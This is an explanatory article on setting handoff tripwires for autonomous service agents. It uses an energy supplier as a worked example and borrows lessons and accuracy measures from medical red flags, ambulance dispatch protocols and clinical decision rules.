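# Designing escalation tripwires for autonomous agents: lessons from medical red flags and emergency dispatch

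## Red flags, dispatch protocols and the measures used to judge them

An AI agent is an AI system that handles cases and takes actions with tools, without a person approving each step. A customer-service agent, for example, might read a complaint, look up the account, issue a refund and close the case. The agent either acts on a case or passes it to a human. Designers can settle part of that choice in advance by setting a tripwire, a condition that, when met, ends the agent's authority to continue alone and requires a human to take over. Passing the case to a human, along with its context, is called the handoff, though many companies call it escalation.

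Suppose an energy supplier runs an agent that handles 10,000 cases a week. Nearly all of them concern bills, meter readings and changes of address. About 50 need a human because the customer mentions a smell of gas, depends on powered medical equipment or talks of suicide. An agent that handed over every case would be an expensive way to route cases to staff, but one that handed over none would sooner or later send a payment reminder to somebody whose ventilator is about to lose power. The designer has to pick out cues, meaning anything observable in the case, the planned action or the agent's own state that bears on whether the case needs a human.

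Doctors and ambulance services have worked on this problem for decades, and they have counted their mistakes.

### Red flags and triage

A red flag is a symptom or a fact in the patient's history that clinicians take as a warning of serious disease. Red flags are best known from back pain, where they were first described in the 1980s, according to *Chronic Low Back Pain*. Back pain rarely has a serious cause such as cancer, fracture, infection or cauda equina syndrome (compression of the nerves at the base of the spine). To check for these causes, clinicians ask every patient about red flags such as past cancer or unexplained weight loss, and most patients have neither.

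Clinicians have never settled on one definition of a red flag. Storari, Piai and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Definition of Red Flags in Musculoskeletal Care*, compared the wording in fourteen guidelines and reviews of guidelines, then proposed defining red flags as signs or symptoms that raise the suspicion of a serious or life-threatening condition and may warrant referral. This definition requires only suspicion, not a diagnosis. Similarly, a tripwire for the smell of gas does not have to establish that there is a leak. Storari and colleagues acknowledge that a red flag gives no clear guidance on how urgent the referral is. For example, a history of cancer may justify a referral without showing whether it should happen today or next month.

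*Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers* uses a narrower working definition, limiting the term to further symptoms that a doctor would look for to exclude serious illness and that would change how the doctor manages the case. This is also a good test for a tripwire, because there is little point in looking for a cue that would not change what anyone does next.

Triage means sorting cases by urgency before anyone has fully assessed them. Scott and Clawson (2026), in *Does The MPDS Over-Triage?*, divide it into evaluation, prioritisation and resource allocation. Red flags help with evaluation and somewhat with prioritisation. Ambulance dispatchers have also had to decide whom to send and how fast, which red flags don't specify.

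### How ambulance dispatch works

A dispatch protocol is the set of questions and rules an emergency call-taker uses to assign a priority and send help. Bohm and Kurland (2018), in *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, sort the protocols into two families. English-speaking countries mainly use the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), which gives the call-taker a script. Nordic and other European countries tend to use criteria-based dispatch, which relies on the call-taker's experience to conduct the interview. Under both, the call-taker first matches the call to a listed chief complaint, such as chest pain or a fall.

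In the MPDS the answers to the scripted questions lead to a code. Clawson and Dernocoeur (2001), in *Determinant Codes Versus Response*, give the example 12-D-2, where 12 is the protocol for seizures, D (Delta) is the level and 2 picks out continuous or multiple seizures. *‘Blue-lighting’ seizure-related needs in care homes*, a study of ambulance calls in north-west England, lists answers that separate the levels on that protocol:

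- **Alpha:** the patient is no longer fitting and breathes regularly.
- **Bravo:** the patient is under 35 and still fitting, but breathes effectively.
- **Charlie:** the patient has a focal fit, one that starts in a single part of the brain, and is not alert.
- **Delta:** the patient is not breathing, or the fits are continuous or repeated.

Echo, the level above these, is for emergencies such as a cardiac arrest in which the patient is not breathing at all (code 09-E-01 in *Nine golden codes*). A sixth level, Omega, covers calls that the service may refer elsewhere.

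According to Clawson and Dernocoeur, the letters represent two separate decisions rather than a single scale of severity. One is whether the patient needs a basic or an advanced crew, and the other is whether that crew should use lights and siren. A Charlie call typically gets an advanced crew without lights and siren, while a Bravo call has traditionally got a basic crew with them. The energy supplier faces the same two decisions. A customer who talks of suicide needs a trained person at once, whereas a disputed bill in a dead relative's name may need a specialist but can wait.

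The system also separates the code from the response. The body that maintains the MPDS sets the codes for all users, and each local ambulance service decides what to send for each code. Clawson and Dernocoeur counted 296 codes in 2001 and thought that the average agency used about three responses; Scott and Clawson now put the number of codes at about 900. The call-taker may always send more than the protocol recommends, but may send less only if the patient's condition or situation has since improved.

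Criteria-based dispatch began in King County, around Seattle, which developed its guidelines in 1989 and introduced them a year later. According to the county's *Emergency Medical Dispatch (EMD) Program*, dispatchers ask every caller an opening set of questions, but no others are required. They choose the response by matching the patient's symptoms to listed criteria. *Dispatch guideline adherence and response interval* (Ellensen, Wisborg and colleagues, 2016) describes the system in Norway, where nurses answer the calls. The nurse first establishes where the patient is and whether the patient is conscious, then turns to one of 36 cards. Most cards list their criteria from most to least urgent. The nurse starts at the top, turns each criterion into a question in her own words, and works down until the patient meets one, which determines the response.

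This makes the conversation more natural but harder to audit. Ellensen and colleagues listened to 299 recorded calls and found that the nurses had covered every criterion above the one they chose in only 64% of the calls. The families also label urgency differently. *Paediatric medical emergency calls to a Danish Emergency Medical Dispatch Centre* describes the Danish criteria-based index, in which level A is the most urgent and E the least, the reverse of the MPDS.

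England's NHS 111 telephone line most closely resembles an autonomous agent with human support. Its call handlers have no clinical training and follow a computer program. They ask questions until they reach a symptom that the program cannot safely rule out, and that symptom determines the level of care (Pilbery, Smith and colleagues, 2024, *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services*). Clinicians support the handlers and sometimes take over the call.

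### The two-by-two table

King County counts "oversends", in which an advanced crew goes to a patient who did not need one, and "undersends", in which a patient who needed an advanced crew did not get one. Turning these counts into rates requires choosing a denominator, and most of the confusion in this field starts with that choice.

Suppose the energy supplier's tripwire catches 90% of the cases that need a human and leaves alone 95% of the cases that do not. One week then looks like this:

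| | Needs a human | Does not need a human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hands over | 45 | 498 | 543 |
| Agent goes on alone | 5 | 9,452 | 9,457 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

All the usual measures come from these numbers.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all cases that need a human | 50 / 10,000 | 0.5% |
| Sensitivity | Share of cases needing a human that the tripwire catches | 45 / 50 | 90% |
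| Under-triage | Share of cases needing a human that stay with the agent | 5 / 50 | 10% |
| Specificity | Share of cases not needing a human that the tripwire leaves alone | 9,452 / 9,950 | 95% |
| Over-triage | Share of cases not needing a human that go to one anyway | 498 / 9,950 | 5% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of handoffs that turn out to be necessary | 45 / 543 | 8.3% |
| False-alarm share | Share of handoffs that turn out to be unnecessary | 498 / 543 | 91.7% |
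| Negative predictive value | Share of cases left with the agent that did not need a human | 9,452 / 9,457 | 99.95% |

A tripwire with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity sounds good, and yet eleven of every twelve handoffs are unnecessary. The cause is the base rate. Writing *p* for the base rate, the positive predictive value is

sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

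When *p* is 0.5%, cases that don't need a human outnumber those that do by 199 to 1, so even a 5% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than the 45 hits. If one case in ten needed a human, the same tripwire would produce 900 hits and 450 false alarms a week, and two thirds of the handoffs would be necessary.

Overall accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is close to useless at such low base rates. A tripwire that never fired would score 99.5%, higher than the 95.0% scored by the supplier's tripwire.

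Filling in the columns of the table also requires knowing which cases needed a human. This is decided by a reference standard, a later and better judgement used to score the triage decision. Trauma researchers often use the New Injury Severity Score, which coders calculate from the injuries in the hospital record, and count a patient as severely injured if the score is above 15. Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues (2025), in *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system*, studied ambulance calls around Quebec City and used the paramedics' decision on whether to hurry to hospital as theirs.

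The organisation that maintains the MPDS disputed that choice. Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025), in *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error*, objected that the Quebec team had treated Charlie, Delta and Echo calls alike as urgent, and had then counted every patient who proved stable as over-triage. They argued that a 50-year-old with chest pain needs an advanced crew to examine him, whatever the crew finds. They have a product to defend, but they are right on this point, and it applies to tripwires too. If a customer reports a smell of gas and the engineer finds a blocked drain, the case still needed a human, given what anyone could have known when the customer wrote in. Before it starts counting, the supplier should write down that it will judge handoffs by what could have been known at the time, because scoring them by what the engineer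 finds would count sensible handoffs as false alarms.

### Two meanings of over-triage

The supplier's over-triage is 5% by the table's definition. Many medical researchers would report it as 92%, because they use "over-triage" to mean the false-alarm share.

Both definitions of over-triage are common. Bakidou, Caragounis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit*, compute it as the share of patients without severe injuries who went to a trauma centre, which is 1 − specificity. Dami, Golay and colleagues (2015), in *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre*, use the share of lights-and-siren dispatches that went to patients who were not severely ill, which is 1 − positive predictive value. Rehn, Lossius and colleagues (2012), in *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol in a Norwegian trauma centre*, call 1 − specificity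 the conventional definition but do not use it, because their hospital treats some 3,400 people with minor injuries a year. Hardly any of them would be considered for a trauma team, so including them would make over-triage look tiny. The supplier's 9,452 routine cases have the same effect.

The double meaning of over-triage also affects how researchers apply the American College of Surgeons' acceptable levels for trauma triage. Bakidou and colleagues cite a range of 25–35% and compare it with a figure based on specificity, while Rehn and colleagues cite an earlier range of 25–50% and compare it with a false-alarm share. The supplier's tripwire would easily meet the target under one definition and miss it by a wide margin under the other.

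The false-alarm share can also be the smaller of the two figures. In *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway*, Nilsbakken, Wisborg and colleagues (2025) report over-triage of 89% in the Oslo area, meaning that 89% of lightly injured patients got high priority. In the same data, 1,441 lightly injured and 872 severely injured patients got high priority, so the false-alarm share is 62%. The order flips because the patients came from a trauma registry, which includes everyone met by a trauma team but omits most people with minor injuries who were never sent to one. The study therefore has very few correct low-priority decisions to count. Nilsbakken and colleagues also cite a Finnish study in which 71% of urgent dispatches proved non-urgent, which is a false-alarm share and so comparable with their 62% rather than their 89%.

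The rates a paper reports sometimes don't match its own formula. Nicoletta and colleagues define over-triage as 1 − specificity, but the over-triage rates they report are false-alarm shares. For the standard MPDS priorities, they report 74.7%, but their formula gives 67.4%. Their under-triage rate has the same problem, since they report 7.2% and the formula gives 10%.

Under-triage matters more here because it counts the people the system missed. *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury*, a Swedish study, reports the same 47 missed patients as 11.2% of a group of 421 and as 28.8% of the 163 who were severely injured. *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index*, a study of injured children, repeats the criticism that a conventional method for computing these rates understates under-triage where most injuries are minor, and uses the false-negative rate instead.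 Minor cases make up an even larger share of what service agents handle. The supplier's tripwire misses one emergency in ten, but the supplier could advertise under-triage of 0.05% by dividing its 5 missed cases by the 9,457 that stayed with the agent.

From here on, over-triage means the share of cases not needing a human that go to one anyway (5% for the supplier), and false-alarm share means the share of handoffs that were unnecessary (92%). Under-triage is always a share of the cases that needed a human. A designer needs both false-alarm figures because over-triage measures how much routine work the tripwire interrupts, while the false-alarm share shows how often the staff who receive handoffs are dealing with unnecessary ones. In medicine, Bohm and Kurland found 18 studies of dispatch accuracy but could not pool them because they differed so much. They concluded that the field needs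 common reporting standards before it can agree on acceptable levels.

### How far the medical comparison holds

Dispatch desks and service agents are alike in three ways that affect the arithmetic of escalation. Serious cases are rare in both. Both work with incomplete information, since a call-taker cannot see the patient and the agent often has only a few typed lines. Responders are also limited, so an ambulance sent to a false alarm, or a trained adviser assigned to a billing query, is unavailable for other cases.

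The analogy with medical red flags is weaker when the agent itself is the source of danger. A red flag points to something wrong with the patient, and asking about it does no harm, but an agent can cause harm by cutting off a supply, paying a refund to a fraudster or deleting an account because of a misreading. Some tripwires therefore have to watch the action the agent is about to take, and lists of symptoms offer little guidance on how to write those.

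A dispatch centre also replaces its nurses a few at a time, so last year's error rates remain a fair guide to this year's. A supplier can replace the model behind its agent overnight, and the 90% sensitivity it measured on the old model may not hold for the new one.

Thirty call-takers have different blind spots, and a caller who rings back will probably reach someone else, whereas copies of one model tend to fail on the same inputs. The supplier's five missed cases a week might be scattered at random, or they might all be customers who wrote that the kitchen smelled of rotten eggs and never used the word "gas", in which case writing in again would not help them.

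## Choosing which cues should trigger a handoff

Over several decades, guideline writers kept adding cues to their lists for back pain. Researchers later measured how well the lists worked and found that most of the cues were of very little use. When the supplier finds that its tripwire misses cases, the obvious response is to do much the same, adding "rotten eggs", then "hissing", then "headache", because each addition is sensible on its own.

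### How back pain got its red flags

Verhagen, Downie and colleagues (2017), in *Most red flags for malignancy in low back pain guidelines*, found that two red flags for cancer, night pain and a history of cancer, probably go back to a 1911 report on three women with spinal cancer. Several others match the symptoms in a series of 14 patients at a tumour centre. Reports like these describe only people who had the disease, so they cannot show how many people without it have the same symptoms. Sixteen guidelines together endorsed 13 flags for cancer. Verhagen and colleagues could find neither an origin nor any data on accuracy for five of those flags.

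*Red flags to screen for malignancy and fracture* (Downie, Williams and colleagues, 2013) describes eight guidelines that together endorsed 26 flags for fracture and 27 for cancer. No two guidelines endorsed the same set, and some recommended a scan for any patient with even one flag.

In *Prevalence of and screening for serious spinal pathology* (2009), Henschke, Maher and colleagues followed 1,172 patients with new back pain in Sydney for a year. Clinicians asked each patient 25 red-flag questions at the first visit. Eleven patients (0.9%) had a serious condition. The Johns Hopkins Arthritis Center's summary of the study lists eight fractures, two cases of inflammatory arthritis, one of cauda equina syndrome and no cancers. But 80.4% of the patients had at least one flag, so scanning everyone with a flag would have meant about 940 scans to find at most 11 people with a serious condition.

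The clinicians in Sydney applied the flags less literally. They suspected a serious condition in 11 patients and were right about five of them. The other six were false alarms.

Serious causes are about as rare elsewhere. Rhon, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of non-spinal pathology and red flag diagnoses*, followed 1.2 million back-pain patients in the US military health system and found that 2.9% received a red-flag diagnosis within 90 days. Excluding urinary infections and gynaecological conditions, the figure was 1.5%.

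A few flags did prove useful. Downie and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of 53 flags and found that a history of cancer raised the probability of spinal cancer to 7% in primary care and 33% in an emergency department. Older age, unexplained weight loss and failure to improve within a month each left it below 3%. A Cochrane systematic review, *Physician use of red flags to screen for cancer*, which covers studies up to April 2012, also found a history of cancer very useful. It found that using age over 50 or failure to improve alone would lead doctors to test many people without cancer. For fractures, Cochrane's *Use of red flags to screen for vertebral fractures*, which covers studies up to July 2022, lists steroid use, older age, trauma, and a bruise or graze as the four best flags. Downie and colleagues had picked out the same four nine years earlier.

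The lists also miss people who are ill. Premkumar and colleagues (2018), in *Red Flags for Low Back Pain Are Not Always Really Red*, reviewed the records of 9,940 patients at a spine centre and found that 64% of those with spinal cancer had no associated red flag. That figure apparently leaves out age. Notarangelo, Margelli and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Utility of Red Flags for Detecting Spinal Malignancies*, report that 72% of the cancer patients in that study were over 50. Counting age over 50 as a flag would therefore leave at most 28% of them without one, but it would also flag two thirds of the patients without cancer.

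### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio measures how much a cue should change anyone's mind. It divides the cue's frequency among serious cases by its frequency among all the others:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

A ratio of 1 means the cue is equally common in both groups, so it carries no information. Galliker, Scherer and colleagues (2019), in *Low Back Pain in the Emergency Department*, rate a ratio above 10 as very good, 5 to 10 as good, 2 to 5 as fair and 1 to 2 as poor.

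To get from the base rate to the probability after the cue, convert the base rate to odds (the probability divided by one minus the probability), multiply by the likelihood ratio, and convert back. Much of the evidence on cancer flags comes from Deyo and Diehl (1988), in *Cancer as a cause of back pain*, who examined 1,975 walk-in patients, 13 of whom (0.66%) had cancer. The odds before any question are therefore 13 to 1,962, or 0.0066. With the sensitivities and specificities that Verhagen and colleagues give for this group, a strong flag and a weak one compare as follows:

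| | History of cancer | Age over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 31% | 77% |
| Specificity | 98% | 71% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.31 / 0.02 = 15.5 | 0.77 / 0.29 = 2.7 |
| Odds after the cue | 0.0066 × 15.5 = 0.103 | 0.0066 × 2.7 = 0.018 |
| Probability after the cue | 9.3% | 1.7% |

Failure to improve (sensitivity 31%, specificity 90%) has a likelihood ratio of 3.1 and raises the probability of cancer to 2.0%. A history of cancer is a stronger reason to scan a patient than age over 50, even though it is less sensitive, picking up four of the 13 cancers rather than ten. A doctor who scanned everyone over 50 would find cancer in about one patient in 58, compared with one in 11 among those with a history of it.

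Verhagen and colleagues counted a cancer flag as informative if its likelihood ratio was at least 15, because a ratio of 15 raises the probability of cancer from 0.8% to around 10%. They judged that only a history of cancer and the clinician's own strong suspicion were informative.

The absence of a cue also has a likelihood ratio, (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. For a history of cancer this is 0.69 / 0.98, or 0.70, so never having had cancer lowers a patient's probability only from 0.66% to 0.47%. *Red flag screening for low back pain* (2018), a narrative review, gives this weak reassurance as one of its reasons for rejecting red flags as a screen. The supplier should likewise not treat a case as safe just because no cue appeared.

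All these numbers depend on just 13 patients with cancer, so the 31% sensitivity has a confidence interval of 6% to 56%. The Sydney study could not narrow it because none of its patients had cancer. Likelihood ratios also vary with the setting. At Premkumar and colleagues' spine centre, the ratio for age over 50 was only 1.06, because most patients were over 50 whether or not they had cancer. Similarly, a ratio measured on another company's customers may not hold for the supplier's.

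### Why "any one of these" inflates false alarms

Guidelines that recommend a scan for any single flag join their flags with "or". Each flag added in this way can only raise sensitivity and can only lower specificity. If the flags occur independently, and flag *i* appears in a share *f*ᵢ of the people without the disease, the share of those people with at least one flag is

1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) … (1 − *f*ₙ).

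Ten cues that each appear in 5% of routine cases would together stop 40% of them. If only about 6% of patients answered "yes" to each of 25 questions, 80% would answer "yes" to at least one, which is the rate Henschke and colleagues found.

The formula predicts the false alarm rate for the combined cancer flags almost exactly. Among patients without cancer in Deyo and Diehl's group, 2% had a history of cancer, 29% were over 50, 10% had failed to improve and 6% had lost weight. From these figures, the formula gives a 41% chance that a patient without cancer has at least one flag. Notarangelo and colleagues quote an earlier review that puts the combination's specificity at 60%, which means a false alarm rate of 40%, and its sensitivity at 100%. The combined rule catches all 13 cancers but also flags about 785 people without cancer, so the probability of cancer after a positive result is 1.6%.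 That is lower than for age over 50 alone. The rule also hides its one strong flag, a history of cancer, because a doctor who learns only that the result was positive cannot tell a patient with a 9% chance of cancer from one with a chance below 2%.

Requiring several flags at once reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. In the Sydney study, according to the Johns Hopkins summary, requiring at least one of three fracture flags (significant trauma, prolonged steroid use, age over 70) gave a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 50%. Requiring all three raised the specificity to 100% but cut the sensitivity to 38%, detecting three of the eight fractures.

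A better approach is to use data to choose which cues to combine and how. Deyo and Diehl did this by adding a blood test to the patient's history, and their procedure would have sent 22% of patients for an X-ray, including everyone with cancer. But they tested it on the same 13 cancers they used to build it. A rule fitted to one group of patients partly reflects chance patterns in that group, so it needs to be tested on new patients. Downie and colleagues noted in 2013 that the decision rules available for back pain had not yet been tested this way.

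### A rule with a trial behind it

Emergency doctors have a better-tested example in subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, usually from a burst artery. It can kill within days if doctors miss it, but its main symptom, a sudden severe headache, usually has a harmless cause.

Canadian researchers began by deriving three candidate rules from 1,999 patients with headache. They then tested these on a new group of 2,131 adults at ten emergency departments, as they describe in *Clinical decision rules to rule out subarachnoid hemorrhage for acute headache* (2013). NEJM Journal Watch, which summarised the study, reports that 132 of them (6.2%) had a bleed. The researchers refined one of the three into the Ottawa subarachnoid haemorrhage rule. It applies only to alert adults who have no neurological deficit and whose new headache, not caused by an injury, reached its peak within an hour.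 Doctors should investigate if the patient has any one of six features:

- age 40 or over
- neck pain or stiffness
- a loss of consciousness that somebody witnessed
- onset during exertion
- a "thunderclap" headache, one that peaks instantly
- limited ability to bend the neck forward

*Diagnostic evaluation of suspected aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage after negative CT* (Rawson, Somani and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the rule's refinement and of a later validation on new patients. *Management of patients presenting to the emergency department* (Walton, Hodgson and colleagues, 2022) pools eight studies of the finished rule, including the refinement study.

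| | Patients | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 2,131 | 100% (97.2–100) | 15.3% |
| Validation | 1,153 | 100% (94.6–100) | 13.6% |
| Eight studies pooled | 8,114 | 99.5% (90.8–100) | 23.7% |

The Ottawa rule joins its cues with "or", as the back-pain guidelines do, and has the same weakness. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so it barely raises the probability of a bleed. A negative result is useful because almost everyone with a bleed has at least one of the six cues. Researchers chose the cues for this purpose and then confirmed on new patients that they worked.

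Even so, the rule's benefit is modest. Walton and colleagues calculate that strict use of the rule would still send 76% of patients without a bleed for investigation, and its sensitivity was 94% in one study from Hong Kong. Rawson and colleagues report that six emergency departments did not order fewer scans after adopting the rule. Its entry conditions also exclude many patients. In *External validation of the Ottawa subarachnoid hemorrhage clinical decision rule*, an American study, the rule applied to only 9% of emergency patients with headache. Suzuki, Itokazu and Tokuda (2021), in *External validation for sensitivity of the Ottawa subarachnoid hemorrhage rule*, found that it caught all 56 eligible patients with a bleed at a Japanese hospital, but another 224 patients with a bleed did not meet its entry conditions.

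This tripwire's specificity of 15.3% is too low for a service agent. The supplier would hand over about 8,400 routine cases a week. Emergency doctors can tolerate the false alarms because the rule covers only patients who meet its entry conditions, and about 6% of those patients have a bleed, twelve times the supplier's base rate. The supplier can still copy the method, which is to define the cases the rule covers, choose the cues from data, and test the whole rule on cases that were not used to choose the cues.

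### A procedure for agents

A designer can look for candidate cues in three places.

- **The content of the case:** what the customer writes and what the account shows, such as a smell of gas or a note that someone in the home uses a ventilator. Nearly all medical red flags are of this kind.
- **The action the agent is about to take:** cutting off a supply, paying a large refund or closing an account. Rules that stop a coding agent before it deletes data work on the same principle.
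- **The agent's own uncertainty:** low stated confidence (which may be a poor guide to whether the agent is right), two readings of the same message that disagree, or repeated failures of a tool. The nearest medical equivalent is the clinician's strong suspicion.

Listing candidates is easy, and the back-pain guidelines largely stopped there. The remaining work has five steps.

1. **Define each cue** so tightly that two people reading the same case would agree on whether it is present. Cochrane found that fracture studies often failed to say how much steroid a patient had taken or for how long, which may be why the likelihood ratio for steroid use ranged from about 2 to 48.
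2. **Count the cue in two samples of past cases**, one of cases that needed a human and one of cases that did not. The samples can be of any size relative to each other, because the likelihood ratio needs only the two frequencies. The true base rate comes in afterwards, when the designer works out the probability after the cue.
3. **Estimate what the cue adds to those already chosen.** A cue with a high ratio is redundant if it appears only in cases that another cue already catches.
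4. **Drop any cue that adds nothing**, either because its ratio is close to 1 or because it brings no new catches.
5. **Keep an untested cue only where a miss would be catastrophic.**

The last step needs a limit. Because cancer is catastrophic, no guideline writer wants to remove a red flag for it, which helps explain why lists with little evidence behind them survive. The supplier should therefore keep an untested cue only if it knows the largest number of handoffs the cue could cause in a week, and should set a date for testing the cue.

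The supplier can collect more data than the doctors had. With 50 serious cases a week, it sees more in three weeks than the 132 bleeds in the Ottawa refinement study or the 13 cancers in Deyo and Diehl's study. But someone has to find these cases, so staff need to review a sample of the cases that the agent closed by itself as well as those it handed over. Otherwise the supplier will measure each cue only on emergencies that its existing tripwire catches.

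### Four cues at the energy supplier

Suppose the supplier has reviewed enough cases to estimate how often each of four candidate cues would appear in a typical week. The agent has never had permission to cut off a supply, so the supplier has no past cases from which to estimate how often that cue would appear.

| Cue | In the 50 cases that need a human | In the 9,950 that do not | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the cue | Decision |
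|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reports a smell of gas, however described | 18 | 20 | 179 | 47% | Hand over |
| Customer is angry | 10 | 1,500 | 1.3 | 0.7% | Drop |
| Agent is about to cut off a supply | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Hand over, and test |
| Agent reports low confidence | 20 | 995 | 4 | 2.0% | Ask the customer a question first |

The smell of gas serves this supplier as a warning sign, as a history of cancer does a back-pain clinic, but it is a far stronger one. Its 20 false alarms come from customers who mention things like a leak that an engineer repaired last year. The cue catches only 18 of the 50 cases because the others involve medical equipment or suicide, so the supplier needs separate cues for those.

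For the supplier, customer anger is a cue like "age over 50". Managers would probably propose it early, since angry customers are memorable and some of them have emergencies. If anger is independent of the cues already in the supplier's tripwire, adding it would catch about one of the five serious cases now missed each week, but it would also hand off about 1,400 additional routine cases a week. The supplier may still want a person to deal with angry customers, but that is a decision about service, and those cases belong in a separate queue.

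Cutting off a supply qualifies for the exception in step five because a mistake could kill someone who depends on a ventilator at home. The cue also adds a limited amount of work. If the supplier makes 40 disconnections a week, it will cause at most 40 handoffs a week. Reviewers can record how many the agent got wrong, and after a few months the supplier will have the figures missing from the table.

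Low confidence is the hardest of the four cues to decide on. Its ratio of 4 is only fair on Galliker and colleagues' scale, and a handoff each time would interrupt roughly 945 more routine cases a week. Back pain guidelines offer a middle course when suspicion is weak. According to Verhagen and colleagues, the American College of Physicians suggests that a doctor may start treatment and check later that the patient is recovering. Similarly, the agent can ask the customer a question before it goes on.

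The low-confidence cue would also catch two of the five emergencies that the tripwire misses each week if the agent were as likely to be unsure about those five as about the rest. But the agent may be confident when it misreads "my machine has to charge overnight" as a question about off-peak tariffs, so the supplier should review the missed cases before relying on the cue to catch any of them.

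## Why cues are missed and how to bring them out

The supplier's tripwire misses five emergencies a week, possibly for different reasons. A customer on a ventilator may ask only for another fortnight to pay, so the agent never sees the cue. A second customer may write that the kitchen smells of rotten eggs, which the agent does not connect with gas. A third may mention an oxygen machine in the sixth message of a billing dispute, and the agent may understand what the machine is but still treat the case as a dispute. Better questions would have helped the first customer, and an agent that knew more descriptions of a gas leak would have helped the second. Neither would have helped the third, because the agent had the cue but gave it too little weight.

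Ambulance services are good for studying cues that callers leave out or describe in unexpected words, because they record their calls and a crew soon finds out what was wrong. The evidence on the weight given to cues comes from language-model tests published in 2026.

### What callers leave unsaid

To recognise a cardiac arrest by telephone, a dispatcher has to establish that the patient is unconscious and is not breathing normally. These two cues are among the most important in emergency medicine, yet dispatchers recognised only 65.9% to 93% of arrests in the five cardiac arrest studies that Bohm and Kurland reviewed. The reviewers graded all five studies as very low-quality evidence, so the range is not a sound basis for ranking services.

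Watkins, Jones and colleagues (2021) tried to find out where cues were missed in *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*. They studied 184 patients in cardiac arrest whom ambulances brought to one English hospital over a year. Call handlers had dispatched 134 of these cases (72.8%) as cardiac arrests. The researchers listened to the recordings and noted every symptom the callers mentioned. In 79.8% of the arrests, the caller described somebody unconscious whose breathing was absent, ineffective or noisy, which is enough to identify a cardiac arrest under the protocol, but in the rest the caller never gave that combination.

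The gap between 79.8% and 72.8% represents cues that callers voiced but call handlers did not act on. It is the smaller loss, and with so few patients it could be due to chance. Timing also explains some of it, because the researchers coded the whole call and a few callers gave the decisive symptom late. In 12 of the 50 missed arrests, the call handler realised what was wrong only after choosing the dispatch code, and then gave resuscitation instructions.

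Call handlers usually ask about breathing, even in the cardiac arrests they miss. *Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals*, a study of 936 arrests, found that dispatchers recognised 79% of them. Breathing came up in 98% of the recognised calls that the study analysed and in 95% of the unrecognised ones (109 of 115).

Dispatchers often miss a cue because the caller gives a wrong answer. In perhaps 40% of cardiac arrests, the patient goes on gasping for a while after the heart has stopped. Doctors call this agonal breathing. It looks like breathing to a frightened relative, who may honestly say yes when asked "Is he breathing?" Watkins and colleagues found that callers described the patient as breathing in 30% of the arrests, which cut the odds that the dispatcher recognized the arrest by about 70%. A report of reduced or fluctuating consciousness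 cut those odds by about three quarters.

*Features of Emergency Medical System calls* (Kirby, Voss and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 32 studies and found that agonal breathing was the main difficulty in recognising cardiac arrest. It also describes problems that arise before anyone discusses breathing. Dispatchers recognised arrests later when they pursued the caller's own account of the problem, such as a seizure, before checking consciousness and breathing. Calm callers gave dispatchers false reassurance. Dispatchers were also less likely to follow the protocol or recognise the arrest when the caller was a health professional.

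To recognise agonal breathing, some services ask the caller to put a hand on the patient's belly and report whether it moves, or have the dispatcher time the breaths over ten seconds, instead of asking for the caller's opinion. Both techniques improved recognition. The supplier can do the same in writing by asking "Does anyone at home use a machine to help them breathe?", which customers can answer from what they see. "Is your supply medically essential?" requires a judgement, and plenty of people with a stairlift and an oxygen concentrator would answer no.

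### Serious trouble in ordinary words

Between 2018 and 2023 the emergency dispatch centre in Bologna gave low or medium priority to 382 callers with breathing problems who turned out to be critically ill or in cardiac arrest. Two senior dispatchers later listened to all the recordings. The original dispatchers had seldom asked more than whether the patient was breathing normally. The rhythm of the breathing came up in 7% of the calls and the patient's colour in 4%. The dispatcher had the telephone held close enough to hear the breathing in only 14 calls.

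In 112 of the calls (29%), the caller used a vivid phrase that both reviewers thought indicated something serious. The most common word was "phlegm", in 68 calls, followed by "rattle" in 22. Three callers described soap bubbles in the throat. Clinicians associate "phlegm" with a chest infection, but these callers were probably trying to describe the gurgling of a blocked airway or of agonal breathing.

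Adding "phlegm" to the list of red flags would be premature. The reviewers listened only to calls that had gone wrong, and nobody counted how often callers mention phlegm when the patient has a bad cough, so the word has no known likelihood ratio. So far, it justifies asking another question but not sending an ambulance. Watkins and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the English protocol because they thought more terms would reduce its specificity too much.

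Heart attack calls have the same vocabulary problem. Scott, Olola and colleagues reviewed 1,261 American calls handled under the chest-pain protocol (*9-1-1 Caller-Described Heart Attack Symptoms*). Callers mentioned chest pain or discomfort in 87% of them. The rest described tightness, numbness, pressure or an aching arm, or said that somebody was having a heart attack. Dispatchers are supposed to ask what the caller means by "heart attack", but they did so in only 4 of the 50 calls where that was the whole complaint.

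The sample makes the system look better than it is, because it includes only calls that had already reached the right protocol. It leaves out callers whose words led the dispatcher to a different protocol. The researchers also had no hospital diagnoses, and several of them work for the organisations behind the protocol. Stroke calls give some idea of what such a sample leaves out. One study in Bohm and Kurland's review found that more than a tenth of stroke patients entered the system under the complaint "sick person" and another tenth as falls.

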